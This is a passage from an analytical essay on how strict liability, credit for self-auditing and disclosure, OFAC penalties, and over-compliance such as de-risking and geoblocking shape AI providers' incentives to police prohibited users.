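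Raising the fine makes this worse. At $10,000 a violation, the audit would add $250,000 to the firm's expected fines. A discount for firms that audit helps. To bring expected fines after an audit from $35,000 to below $10,000, the discount has to be more than about 71%, or more than 80% if the audit itself costs $3,000. Let *n* be the number of violations, *p* the share the authority learns of, and *n′* and *p′* the same quantities after an audit. If the fine per violation is *F*, the audit costs *M* and the discount is *c*, the audit saves the firm money when *(1 − c)n′p′F + M < npF*.

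Some audits would reduce the firm's expected fines. If this one raised the share only to 12%, the firm would expect to pay $8,400 and save $1,600. Strict liability would still give the firm too little reason to audit. Suppose each violation does $100 of harm to other people, which equals the expected fine when the firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000. Preventing 30 violations would avoid $3,000 of harm but save the firm only $1,600, so it would turn down a $2,000 audit even though the harm prevented would exceed the audit's cost.

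The firm in Arlen's analysis polices its own employees, who may lose their jobs or go to prison. Users of an AI model have less to fear from an audit, since someone who loses an account can open another or switch to a competitor. An audit might therefore prevent fewer violations. If it cut them only from 100 to 90, the credit would have to exceed about 78% for the developer to gain from auditing.

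The problem affects only some kinds of precaution. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) distinguishes policing, which makes the authority more likely to learn of a violation, from prevention, which only makes violations harder or less rewarding. Strict liability encourages prevention well, because the firm benefits from every violation it stops and creates no new evidence about the others. A strictly liable provider therefore has a much stronger reason to block sign-ups from Tehran, which is mostly prevention, than to search last year's logs for people in Tehran who got through, which is policing.

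### A base penalty and a larger one

As a remedy, Arlen and Kraakman propose charging every firm a base penalty for each violation and a much higher penalty if the firm has failed to monitor, investigate or report. One way to set both amounts is to divide the harm by the chance that the authority learns of the violation. In the example, the harm is $100. Without an audit, the chance is 10%, so the fine is $1,000. With an audit, the chance is 50%, so the fine is $200, an 80% credit.

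The firm then expects to pay 35 fines of $200, or $7,000, if it audits, and $10,000 if it doesn't. The $3,000 it saves equals the harm the audit prevents, so the firm will buy the audit if it costs less than $3,000 and skip it if it costs more.

The firm also needs a reason to report a violation once it has found one. By then it is too late to prevent the violation, and reporting means paying $200 for certain. Keeping quiet risks the full $1,000, so the firm should report if it thinks the authority has more than a 20% chance of finding out. Arlen and Kraakman criticised the federal sentencing guidelines for companies because a large firm that reported and cooperated might get only half off its fine, which is enough to justify reporting only if the firm otherwise has at least an even chance of getting caught.

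Monitoring deters people only if they believe it is happening, and users can't see whether a provider reviews their conversations. A strictly liable provider could say that it does, deter anyone who believes it, and save the cost of reviewing. If users realize this, the announcement no longer deters them. A penalty for failing to monitor makes the announcement more believable, because a court can check afterwards what the provider did.

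Simpler remedies have their own problems. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had given firms some form of privilege that kept their environmental audits out of legal proceedings. But such a privilege can also protect an employee who dumped chemicals. An AI version might stop prosecutors from using a provider's investigation against the user the provider had caught. Another remedy is to keep strict liability but automatically lower the fine as the chance of detection rises, regardless of whether the firm's monitoring was adequate. That removes the penalty on auditing, but a firm that has already found a violation still does better by hiding it.

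### Credit or a full defence

Credit lowers a penalty, whereas a full defence removes liability. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company whose agent pays a bribe to benefit it has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A safe harbour is similar but usually lists in advance the steps a firm has to take. Some proposals for AI include one.

In the example, a full defence would save a firm that audits $10,000, so it gives a stronger reason to audit than an 80% credit. But the 70 violations that still happen do $7,000 of harm, and the firm would pay for none of it. It could keep a reseller that was profitable only because other people bore the harm caused by the reseller's customers. Arlen opposes a full compliance defence for companies but supports agreements that let them avoid a conviction, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer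 Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

A defence appeals to a careful firm mainly because the firm can insist on it in court. OFAC may send a careful firm a letter instead of penalizing it, but the firm has no right to that outcome.

### What earns credit from OFAC

OFAC described a good program in its 2019 *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, which has five parts:

- **Management commitment.** Senior managers approve the program and give the compliance staff enough money and authority.
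- **Risk assessment.** The firm works out how it might end up serving sanctioned people. An AI provider might start with its resellers and free accounts.
- **Internal controls.** These include written procedures and screening software.
- **Testing and auditing.** People independent of the staff they are checking find out whether the controls work, and the firm fixes what doesn't.
- **Training.** Employees learn the rules that affect their jobs.

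The firm Arlen describes has reason to avoid testing and auditing. The framework sets no percentage discount for testing and auditing, but OFAC may consider an effective compliance program when deciding whether a case is egregious. For a company that sells cheap subscriptions, this could be worth more than any ordinary discount, because a finding that the case is egregious can multiply the base penalty by hundreds.

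Self-disclosure has a more definite value. Suppose an AI provider discovers that a sanctioned person paid it $20. If the case isn't egregious, disclosure cuts the base penalty from $1,000 to $10, so disclosing lowers the expected base penalty if OFAC has more than a 1% chance of finding out anyway. For a single $60,000 contract, also in a non-egregious case, disclosure cuts the base penalty from $100,000 to $30,000, which raises that threshold to 30%. In an egregious case, disclosure only halves the base penalty, so the threshold is 50%.

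A firm that keeps quiet about an egregious violation, then cooperates fully once OFAC finds out, may get 40% off the maximum penalty. It would then pay 60% of the maximum, compared with 50% if it had come forward. Unless OFAC also gave it credit for cooperating after the disclosure, the firm would gain from coming forward only if it thought OFAC had more than an 83% chance of finding out. OFAC's credit therefore rewards disclosure more generously for small, innocent mistakes than for the violations it most needs to hear about.

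Other pressures, however, encourage firms to disclose violations. A serious violation usually has more witnesses, and the Treasury's proposed rewards for whistleblowers would give them a reason to talk. A firm that finds an ordinary violation and hides it also risks turning it into an egregious one, since its managers now know about it.

A firm can notify OFAC before it finishes investigating, as long as it sends the details within a reasonable time. But senior management has to authorise the disclosure. If an analyst on an AI company's abuse team wrote to OFAC on her own initiative, OFAC would treat her as a whistleblower, and the company wouldn't earn the discount. In 2009 the agency estimated that a disclosure would take ten hours of paperwork, which seems too low for a company that has to reconstruct a year of activity on chatbot accounts.

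Firms can also earn credit by fixing the problem, for example by closing the accounts, finding out how the users got in and changing the controls. Credit for repairs has fewer drawbacks than credit for auditing. A repair mainly prevents future violations, so the firm benefits from it even without credit.

### Whether firms respond

OFAC doesn't publish how many disclosures it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether giving credit for them leads to more. In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that, in export control cases, it would treat deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, wrote in January 2024 that disclosures of potentially serious violations had risen by almost 80% in fiscal year 2023, while total disclosures had stayed about the same.

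That is what Arlen and Kraakman would predict from raising the penalty for not disclosing violations. But the department had also imposed many new controls on Russia and China in 2022, which gave firms more rules to break and more reason to check their sales. The policy also changed halfway through the fiscal year. The figures suggest that firms respond to the terms of disclosure, but they don't measure how strongly.

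Researchers have studied environmental law more closely. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived civil penalties for violations that a firm finds through a documented audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. If the auditing is systematic and the firm meets the other conditions, the EPA can waive the whole punitive part of the fine, though it can still collect the money the firm saved by breaking the rules. This waiver is more generous than OFAC's credit for a serious violation and much closer to a full defence.

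In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled data on the policy to learn what leads firms to use it. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently taken enforcement measures against them. This fits the theory, because an inspection makes it seem more likely that the authority will find out anyway. It also means that a discount may do little unless the authority looks for violations.

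Stretesky, in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, asked much the same question with a case-control study comparing companies that disclosed violations with companies that didn't. He found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made a company more likely to disclose. The two studies' results may differ because one looked at individual facilities and the other at whole companies, and an inspection at one plant may not worry a company with fifty. Neither study was an experiment, and inspectors don't choose their targets at random.

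*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities behaved better after committing to police their own compliance under the EPA's policy, and how regulators enforced the Clean Air Act against them. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean past records, but none among those with worse records.

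Facilities with clean records might have improved anyway, so the study doesn't prove that the policy caused the improvement. It does suggest that regulators should consider a firm's record when deciding how much to trust its promise to self-police. An AI provider with a good abuse team might improve further under a credit scheme, while one that has ignored abuse for years might disclose a few violations and change little else.

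The seriousness of the violations firms disclose matters as much as their number. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 article, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that firms reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. If firms treated OFAC the same way, it would receive many disclosures about misspelled names but few about rogue subsidiaries. Some firms do report serious violations, as Microsoft and Extreme Networks did when they disclosed ones involving their Russian staff.

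### Programs that exist for show

Credit for having a compliance program, unlike credit for disclosure, depends on someone judging whether the program is real. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that companies can adopt codes of conduct, training and compliance offices largely for show. Courts and regulators reward these measures because they are easy to see, although she found little evidence that they reduce misconduct. She argued that this leads to too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programs that may not work.

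In the audit example, a firm could save money by setting up a fake program that costs almost nothing and neither prevents nor finds violations. If the authority believes the program is real and gives the 80% credit, the firm expects to pay ten fines of $200, or $2,000. A firm with a real audit pays $7,000 because its audit exposes more violations. The fake program would be the more expensive choice only if the authority detected it and charged the full $1,000 per violation more than 62.5% of the time. If the real audit cost $2,000 to run, that threshold would rise to 87.5%.

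An AI company could convincingly fake a compliance program by publishing a long safety policy, hiring a small team and buying software that flags thousands of conversations nobody reads. A regulator who visited would see all three. To judge the program, the regulator would need to know how many flags led to a closed account, or send in test accounts that imitate sanctioned users and count how many get through.

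Toffel and Short explain why disclosure is harder to fake than joining a voluntary program or adopting a code of conduct. A bad firm can do either of those almost as easily as a good one, so they reveal little about the firm. Admitting a violation is riskier because it gives the authority a reason to look further, and a firm with more to hide has more to lose from that. Disclosure is therefore a more reliable basis for credit than joining a program, even if many disclosures concern small matters.

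### Logs, red teams and abuse investigations

Each way an AI provider looks for problems can create evidence against it. The provider can search its logs for prohibited actors, investigate users whose conversations look suspicious, or pay red-teamers (testers who try to get a model to do dangerous things before criminals do).

Searching the logs most closely resembles Arlen's audit. Suppose the provider with 1,000 sanctioned subscribers in the earlier example thinks OFAC has a 5% chance of finding them. If the case is ordinary and the provider does nothing, it expects a base penalty of $600,000, which is 5% of $12 million. If it finds all the accounts and discloses them, the base penalty is $120,000. The search is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $480,000.

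But the search might turn up an old email warning a manager about the accounts, and OFAC could then call the whole case egregious. If the provider thinks there is a 1% chance of this, its expected base penalty is about $2.9 million if it does nothing and about $22.8 million if it searches and discloses. OFAC might collect far less than the full amount in an egregious case, as Binance's settlement suggests. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise the provider to improve its blocking for the future and not search last year's logs.

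Firms can also get credit only where an authority has the power to grant it. A provider that finds a sanctioned missile maker among its customers can disclose this to OFAC and ask for a lower penalty. If it finds a fraudster, it can tell the police, but they can't reduce what it may owe the victims. Telling the victims how its model helped the fraudster may help them sue the provider.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that liability to victims discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A red-team report that a model is useful for cyberattacks could help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. It would also show that the developer knew of the danger, which could lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of other dangerous products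 have the same incentive not to look for risks, but regulators often require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because AI is less regulated and society depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

He doesn't think strict liability would solve this. Evidence of carelessness would matter less to whether the developer was liable, but it could still increase the damages. Strict liability could also make the problem worse in some cases. Suppose a developer is choosing between hosting a model and publishing its parameters, and a criminal later uses the model in a cyberattack. If the developer hosts the model, its logs may prove that the criminal used it, but if it publishes the parameters, the victim may never find out which model was involved. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will call publication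 careless. Under strict liability, it only has to consider the chance that the victim can prove causation.

The best reply is that a developer sued for negligence is better off if it can show that it looked for risks. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. A developer that had run no tests could not make this defense. Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose information it would not have volunteered. Ramakrishnan himself cites research suggesting that lawyers for injured drivers helped bring about car recalls by investigating defects.

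This reply is persuasive for tests that every competent developer runs, because skipping them would look bad in court. It is weaker for unusual tests that might reveal a danger nobody has thought of, which are also the tests society would learn most from. A jury is unlikely to notice that such a test is missing, and a victim who did notice would still have to show that running it would have prevented the injury. That is hard to prove without the test's results, although courts sometimes relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims.

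Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that injure someone and have failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or to hire independent investigators. Like Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, this would add a penalty for failing to investigate on top of ordinary compensation. However, a developer would pay the extra damages only after a victim had won a case, and the victim would have less evidence if the developer had never investigated.

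He doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, with officials or independent experts checking how well they do it. Developers would then have to investigate even if they expected no credit for it. But if victims could still use the findings in court, developers would have a reason to investigate no more than the rule required.

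## Why strict rules can shut out lawful users

A provider that doesn't want to search its logs or pay for better screening can still avoid most prohibited actors by turning away everyone who slightly resembles one. Refusing or restricting lawful dealings to avoid the risk of a violation is called over-compliance. The people refused bear most of the harm, so the provider has little reason to consider it.

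### The provider's cutoff and society's

Suppose a provider thinks a new user has probability *p* of being a prohibited actor. A lawful user brings in a profit of *m*, and a prohibited one brings an expected penalty of *F*, which accounts for the chance that nobody finds out. If the provider serves the user, it gains *(1 − p)m* on average and loses *pF*, so it serves them only if *p* is at most *m/(m + F)*.

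Society's calculation has the same form. Let *W* be the total benefit of serving a lawful user, including what the service is worth to the user beyond its price, and let *H* be the harm from serving a prohibited one. Serving the user is worthwhile for society if *p* is at most *W/(W + H)*.

In an invented example, serving a user earns the provider $50 in profit and produces $500 in total benefit, while a harmful user causes $100,000 in harm and an expected penalty of the same amount. The provider turns users away once the risk of harm exceeds about 0.05%, or one user in 2,000. Serving them would still benefit society up to a risk of about 0.5%, or one in 200. Although the penalty equals the harm, the provider is ten times too cautious because it pays for all the harm and keeps only a tenth of the benefit.

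Now suppose 1,000 people sign up from a city where the risk is 0.2%, so two are prohibited actors. Serving them all would earn the provider $49,900 and cost it $200,000 in expected penalties, so it refuses the whole city. Serving the city would have brought $499,000 in benefits from the 998 lawful users and caused $200,000 of harm, so the refusal leaves society $299,000 worse off.

The same strict rule can lead to too little screening, rather than over-compliance, if the authority rarely enforces it. If the authority penalises only 1% of violations and the fine is still $100,000, *F* falls to $1,000 and the provider's cutoff rises to about 4.8%. The provider will then serve a group in which 2% are prohibited, earning $29,000 per 1,000 users while society loses about $1.5 million. It would also decline to buy a perfect identity check at $30 per user, because the check would cost $30,000 and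 save it only $20,000 in penalties. That check would have prevented $2 million of harm.

*H* should include only the harm that a refusal prevents. If nine out of ten refused criminals find an equally good model elsewhere, *H* falls to $10,000 and society's cutoff rises to about 4.8%. (*W* falls too if lawful users can switch as easily, but a criminal may search harder for a substitute than a student does.)

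### Gatekeepers and benefits that go to others

Lawyers and economists call a firm in this position a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they don't commit or mainly profit from but might be able to prevent, as accountants might prevent a client's fraud. Its conditions include that ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and that the gatekeeper can stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer looks for another way in. The first condition often holds for AI misuse, because the wrongdoer may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The second will be harder to meet as open-weight models improve, because people whom a provider blocks can use those models instead.

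*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) explains why strict liability suits gatekeepers less well than wrongdoers. Someone who benefits from an activity and must pay for the harm it causes will weigh the harm against the benefits. An internet company that must pay for its customers' wrongs has little to weigh against the harm, because most of the benefits go to the customers.

His example is a website full of photographs. Put in dollars, each photograph is worth $200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes somebody's copyright, which does $1,000 of harm, and the penalty is the same amount. Two filters are available, and each costs $20 per photograph. Filter A catches half the infringing pictures and makes no mistakes. Filter B catches 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. An owner who runs her own server bears every cost and benefit, while a company that hosts the site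 for a fixed fee bears only the filtering and the penalties:

| Filter | Net value per photograph to an owner who hosts her own site | Cost per photograph to a hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| A | $120 | $70 |
| B | $110 | $60 |

The owner chooses filter A, which is also best for society. The hosting company chooses B because it loses nothing when B removes lawful pictures.

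Hamdani shows that lowering the penalty doesn't solve the problem for a company paid a fixed fee. The company loses nothing by removing one more suspicious picture, so it will do so to avoid even a tiny penalty. A free chatbot account that brings in no money is similar because *m* is zero, which makes the provider's cutoff zero whatever the penalty.

Hamdani thinks a lower penalty can work if the company takes a share of the site's revenue. With a 10% share, a penalty below $200 makes the company prefer A to B. But he compares only the two filters, and the company could also use neither. At a $200 penalty, it would break even with no filter and lose $11 per photograph with A. A beats no filter only if the penalty exceeds $420, but at that level the company prefers B, so no single penalty leads it to choose A.

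The cutoff model has the same problem. A penalty of $10,000, a tenth of the harm, would move the provider's cutoff to society's cutoff of 0.5%. But a screening tool that prevents $100,000 of harm would then save the provider only $10,000, so the provider would still buy too little screening.

Competition might help, since customers would rather not deal with a company that blocks them by mistake. Hamdani doubts that it helps enough, because customers can't easily compare how companies police their users, switching costs money, and a company known for leniency would attract wrongdoers. He suggests that the law could at least require companies to tell customers when they remove something, so that innocent customers can object.

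Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, are more favourable to liability. In their model, firms pay a platform to reach its users, and some of the firms are harmful. If the harmful firms could pay for all the harm they did, the platform would not need to be liable. If they can't, it often makes sense for the platform to pay some or all of the rest, which leads it to charge firms more or audit them. They find that the best amount may be less than the full remaining harm, because a platform that owes all of it may audit too much.

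Unlike Hamdani, they conclude that mistaken refusals are a reason for the same or greater liability. Their platform loses a paying customer each time it blocks a safe firm, which discourages it from auditing, while Hamdani's hosting company loses nothing by blocking one. An AI company is more like their platform when it charges a bank close to the most the bank would pay, and more like Hamdani's host when it gives students free accounts. If this comparison holds, strict liability will tend to shut out free and cheap users first.

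Higher prices are also unlikely to deter malicious users of AI. In Hua and Spier's model, higher prices deter harmful firms only if those firms value the platform less than safe firms do. A fraudster who makes $10,000 a month with a chatbot will put up with a price rise that a student won't.

Hua and Spier's *Platform Liability Rules* (2023) presents a second model, in which strict liability has an advantage when a service is free. Harmed users receive compensation, which works like a rebate and encourages more people to join. This advantage matters little here, because a malicious user's victims mostly have no relationship with the provider.

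### What negligence demands of a court

A court applying negligence could tell the provider in the example that it will owe nothing if it takes reasonable care, defined as refusing anyone whose risk is above 0.5%. The provider would then earn $50 from each lawful user below that threshold and face no penalty for the occasional prohibited one, so it would serve everyone below the threshold, including the city it refused under strict liability.

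It would also refuse users above the line, as long as the expected penalty for serving a prohibited one was at least $10,000. Strict liability produces the right cutoff only when the expected penalty is exactly $10,000, but under negligence any higher penalty also works, so the authority can overestimate the harm without driving lawful users away. Negligence does not make up for weak enforcement, however. At an expected penalty of $1,000, the provider would ignore the court's standard and serve users up to the same 4.8%.

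The case for a fault-based rule assumes that the court sets the standard of care correctly. Hamdani notes that the court would need to know how much monitoring costs and how well it works, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. As in the example of Hand's formula, it would also have to count the losses of lawful users, who aren't part of a victim's lawsuit.

If the provider can't predict what the court will consider careless, negligence starts to resemble strict liability. Suppose a user whom the provider ought to serve poses a 0.4% risk of disaster, and there is a 20% chance that a jury would afterward wrongly find it careless to have served them. The expected penalty is 0.4% × 20% × $100,000, or $80. This is more than the $50 profit, so the provider refuses the user.

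Legislators or regulators could reduce this uncertainty by specifying in advance how much monitoring a firm must do. Hamdani thinks such rules are more predictable in the short run but may be out of date by the time a court applies them.

A negligence rule can also shut out lawful users when the checks it requires cost more than the provider earns from them. If reasonable care includes a $60 check on each user, a provider that makes $50 from each will close the service to them, even though each lawful user would have gained $450.

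### Reporting too many people

Firms can protect themselves by reporting customers as well as by refusing them. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that must report suspicious transfers to the government. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent one. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transfer, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

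Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering. A bank's software flags 108 of the 1,000, including nine of the ten. Each report costs the bank $50, and investigators uncover 10% of the laundering it doesn't report. If monitoring costs nothing, the bank will report the flagged transfers once the fine for each unreported case that investigators uncover exceeds $6,000. Once the fine exceeds $446,000, the bank will also report the other 892 transfers, to avoid missing the one that is laundering. One in 100 of the reports the police receive will then be correct, instead of one in 12.

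Takáts found signs of this in American data. Fines rose steeply around the turn of the century. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then fell. The Treasury's financial crimes agency complained of "defensive filing". But these are national trends, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001.

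Italian evidence points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data to study how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, particularly if the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to poor-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure on banks improves their reports until the fines become excessive. Inspections may also be better than fines at teaching banks what to look for.

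Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging firms a fee for each report, so that they have some reason not to report innocent people. AI companies would face a similar imbalance if they were liable for every killer they failed to report to the police but owed nothing to innocent users, such as novelists, whom they reported by mistake.

### Closed accounts and lost correspondent banks

Much of the evidence on over-compliance concerns banks, which call it de-risking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed 406 American banks, including 115 that operate near the Mexican border. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) estimates that 80% of the border banks had closed accounts over the risk of breaking anti-money-laundering rules. It also estimates that 80% of them limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted more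 attention from regulators. RegReport (2018) gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points for both figures.

The first figure includes any bank that closed even one account, so it doesn't show how many customers lost accounts or how many of them were lawful. Small businesses that handle a lot of cash were among the most common customers to lose accounts. Some of the customers may have turned to other ways of moving money, which GAO says are generally less transparent and easier to use for laundering, so closing an account can make crime harder to detect.

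Large banks have also stopped serving some smaller foreign banks. A correspondent bank holds accounts for banks in other countries so that their customers can make payments abroad. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the national authorities that responded and three quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. The number of relationships fell by about 25% between 2011 and 2020, according to *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

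Over-compliance explains only part of this. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money lost more relationships, which is partly what the rules are meant to achieve. The remaining relationships also carried more business in 2020, when the number of relationships fell by 4% while the volume of payments rose by 2% and their value by 7%.

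In newer research, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied exporters in emerging Europe whose banks had lost correspondent banks because of stricter enforcement of financial crime rules. The exporters sold less abroad and didn't make up for it at home, and their revenue and employment fell. Few of them are likely to have been launderers, so this is good evidence that enforcement against banks also harms their innocent customers.

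Crozet and Hinz (2020) estimated that the sanctions between Western countries and Russia after 2014 cost $4.2 billion a month in lost trade. Most of the loss to Western exporters was in products that Russia's food embargo didn't cover. They used French customs records to rule out consumer boycotts and a general sense that Russia had become risky, and found that disrupted trade finance played an important part. A French firm could lawfully sell many of these goods, but it needed a bank willing to handle the payment.

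### Charities and medicine

Charities that work in war zones are unattractive customers for banks because their payments go to dangerous places and earn little in fees. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents such charities, published a survey of 305 American nonprofits working abroad. About two thirds had trouble with their banks. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which affected 37%, but only 6% had lost an account. Some carried cash instead, which is riskier for their staff and much harder to trace.

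Lawful trade can still be hard to arrange, as sales of medicine to Iran show. American sanctions have long exempted most medicine, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks and suppliers were refusing to handle the trade. It blamed the breadth of the sanctions and threatening statements by American officials. Iran's mismanagement and lack of foreign currency also restricted its imports, so it's difficult to say how much of any medicine shortage was due to banks and suppliers being more cautious than the law required.

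### Websites that block whole countries

A website can refuse every visitor from a country with one setting, which costs much less than working out which visitors the law allows. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) made the first large measurement of this practice, known as geoblocking. They tried to open about 8,000 of the world's most popular sites through home internet connections in 177 countries, then looked for the refusal pages of seven companies that deliver web content for other sites.

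Geoblocking made three sites unavailable in the median country and 71 in Syria, the most of any country. Iran, Sudan, Cuba and Russia also had especially high rates. Financial sites were particularly likely to block these countries, which suggests that sanctions were a major reason. The method missed sites that blocked visitors in other ways, so the true numbers were probably higher.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) ran a more thorough test in Cuba for *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*. They tried 10,093 sites from a home connection and traced where each failure occurred, to separate blocking by websites from censorship by the Cuban government. They found 546 sites that blocked Cuba, 88% of which gave no useful explanation. The earlier study found only 66 sites blocking Cuba, but it looked for fewer kinds of blocking, so the difference doesn't show that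 blocking increased.

Some of these refusals are hard to justify legally. In *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States*, Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024) point to bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers that doesn't require an account. They think sanctions don't apply to it, yet nobody in Cuba could open it.

Companies that screen users by location can also block people who have left a sanctioned country. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed accounts that it linked to Iran and other embargoed places. Some belonged to people who lived in Canada or Europe and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. In July 2019 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, cut off users in Iran and several other embargoed territories from private projects and paid services, but left public projects open to them.

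### How much is due to strict liability

Under American sanctions law, firms face strict liability along with very large fines, complicated rules and bad publicity. Any of these could make a firm refuse lawful customers, and the studies of banks and websites don't separate their effects.

The border banks are evidence that firms can over-comply without strict liability. They mainly feared the Bank Secrecy Act, whose civil penalties generally depend on wilful or negligent violations. Websites have also blocked whole countries because of privacy law. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) describes a refusal page with a message that the visitor's country was blocked "due to GDPR", the EU's data protection regulation. The EU's top court later held that fines under that regulation require an intentional or negligent breach, but firms couldn't be sure of this in 2018.

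OFAC's penalty schedule also suggests that strict liability explains only part of the problem. Suppose a provider unknowingly takes a $20 payment from a sanctioned subscriber and doesn't disclose it, and OFAC has a 5% chance of finding out. The ordinary base penalty is $1,000, so the expected penalty is about $50. If there is also a 1% chance that OFAC, having found the payment, will call the case egregious, the $377,700 base penalty for that category adds about $189. In this example, the risk of being judged reckless adds almost four times as much to the expected penalty as liability without fault. BNP Paribas, which pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion, had violated sanctions knowingly, so banks would have had reason to fear a similar penalty even under a fault-based rule.

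Each of these fears deters providers more when profits are low. With an expected penalty of $10,000, a provider will tolerate a 9% risk from a customer worth $1,000 but only a 0.01% risk from one worth $1. Cuba is a small, poor market, so many sites would lose almost nothing by blocking it, even if the penalty were modest. Providers also have their reputations to protect, and a headline about serving a terrorist can cost more than the fine.

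Strict liability gives a firm a distinct reason to refuse even a customer it has checked carefully, because care is no defence. Researchers could try to measure this effect by comparing account refusals in Britain and the EU, though the war in Ukraine would complicate the comparison.

### Whether licences and comfort letters bring firms back

A licence that makes some dealings lawful reduces *p*, the chance that serving a user is a violation. If the profit from a user is $1 and the expected penalty for a violation is $10,000, the licence has to bring that chance below one in 10,000 before the firm will serve the user again. A licence with vague conditions may not reduce it that far.

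The US general licences for Cuba seem not to have stopped firms from shutting out lawful users. Oppenheimer and colleagues explain that OFAC permitted free internet services such as email in 2010, then extended the licence to paid services and allowed online courses in 2015. Hundreds of sites were still blocking Cuba when the researchers tested them in May 2022. The licence for courses covers material "at the undergraduate level or below" but doesn't define that level. Another provision lets Cuban officials use widely available free services but not paid ones, so a firm that offers both has to know who its customers are. OFAC published further guidance in May 2024, after the test, so the results can't show whether it helped. No one ran the same test before 2015, so the licences may still have led some firms to stop blocking Cuba.

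Regulators can also clarify the rules too late. Ablove and colleagues describe how Slack and Amazon Web Services withdrew support in Russia immediately after the United States announced new sanctions, and how OFAC then had to clarify that it wanted information to keep flowing.

General reassurance didn't stop the decline in correspondent banking. In 2016 the Treasury and American bank regulators said that firms corrected about 95% of compliance deficiencies without a penalty or enforcement action. International organisations also clarified what regulators expected of banks, according to *Closing the loop* (2020), a paper on bank supervision. The number of correspondent relationships kept falling through 2020, though it might have fallen faster without these efforts.

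Governments have given banks more specific assurances about trade with Iran. In early 2020 Switzerland opened a payment channel for food and medicine, and the US Treasury assured participating banks that they could use it without breaking sanctions. The first payment covered €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs, so the assurance persuaded at least one bank. Britain, France and Germany built their own channel, INSTEX, to avoid using the dollar. Its owners closed it in 2023 after one transaction and blamed Iran for blocking others, so INSTEX's failure doesn't prove that European firms were too frightened to trade.

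GitHub is the clearest case of a company restoring a withdrawn service under a licence. In January 2021 it announced that OFAC had given it a specific licence to offer its full service in Iran, including private projects and paid accounts. Because the licence named GitHub and described what the company could do, its lawyers had much less to guess about than those at companies relying on the Cuban licences. But getting the licence took about two years. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and had the resources to wait, while a small company with a few hundred Iranian users would probably just keep the block.

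## What AI providers can detect and how they have responded

Providers have to identify prohibited actors from incomplete data, and some of these actors leave much clearer traces than others. If providers could tell prohibited actors from lawful users at no cost, they would never need to block a whole country.

### What a hosted provider can check

The company behind a hosted model can draw on five kinds of evidence:

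| Evidence | Listed persons | People in embargoed territories | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity | Finds those who use their own names | Finds some, from the card's country | Finds few, mostly people it has banned before |
| Location | Little help | Finds most who don't hide it | Little help |
| Ownership | Finds fronts whose records name the real owner | Finds subsidiaries of companies based there | Little help |
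| Links between accounts | Finds other accounts of a known person | Finds other accounts of a known person | Finds other accounts of a known person |
| Conduct | Finds a few who reveal who they are | Finds a few who mention where they are | The main way to find them |

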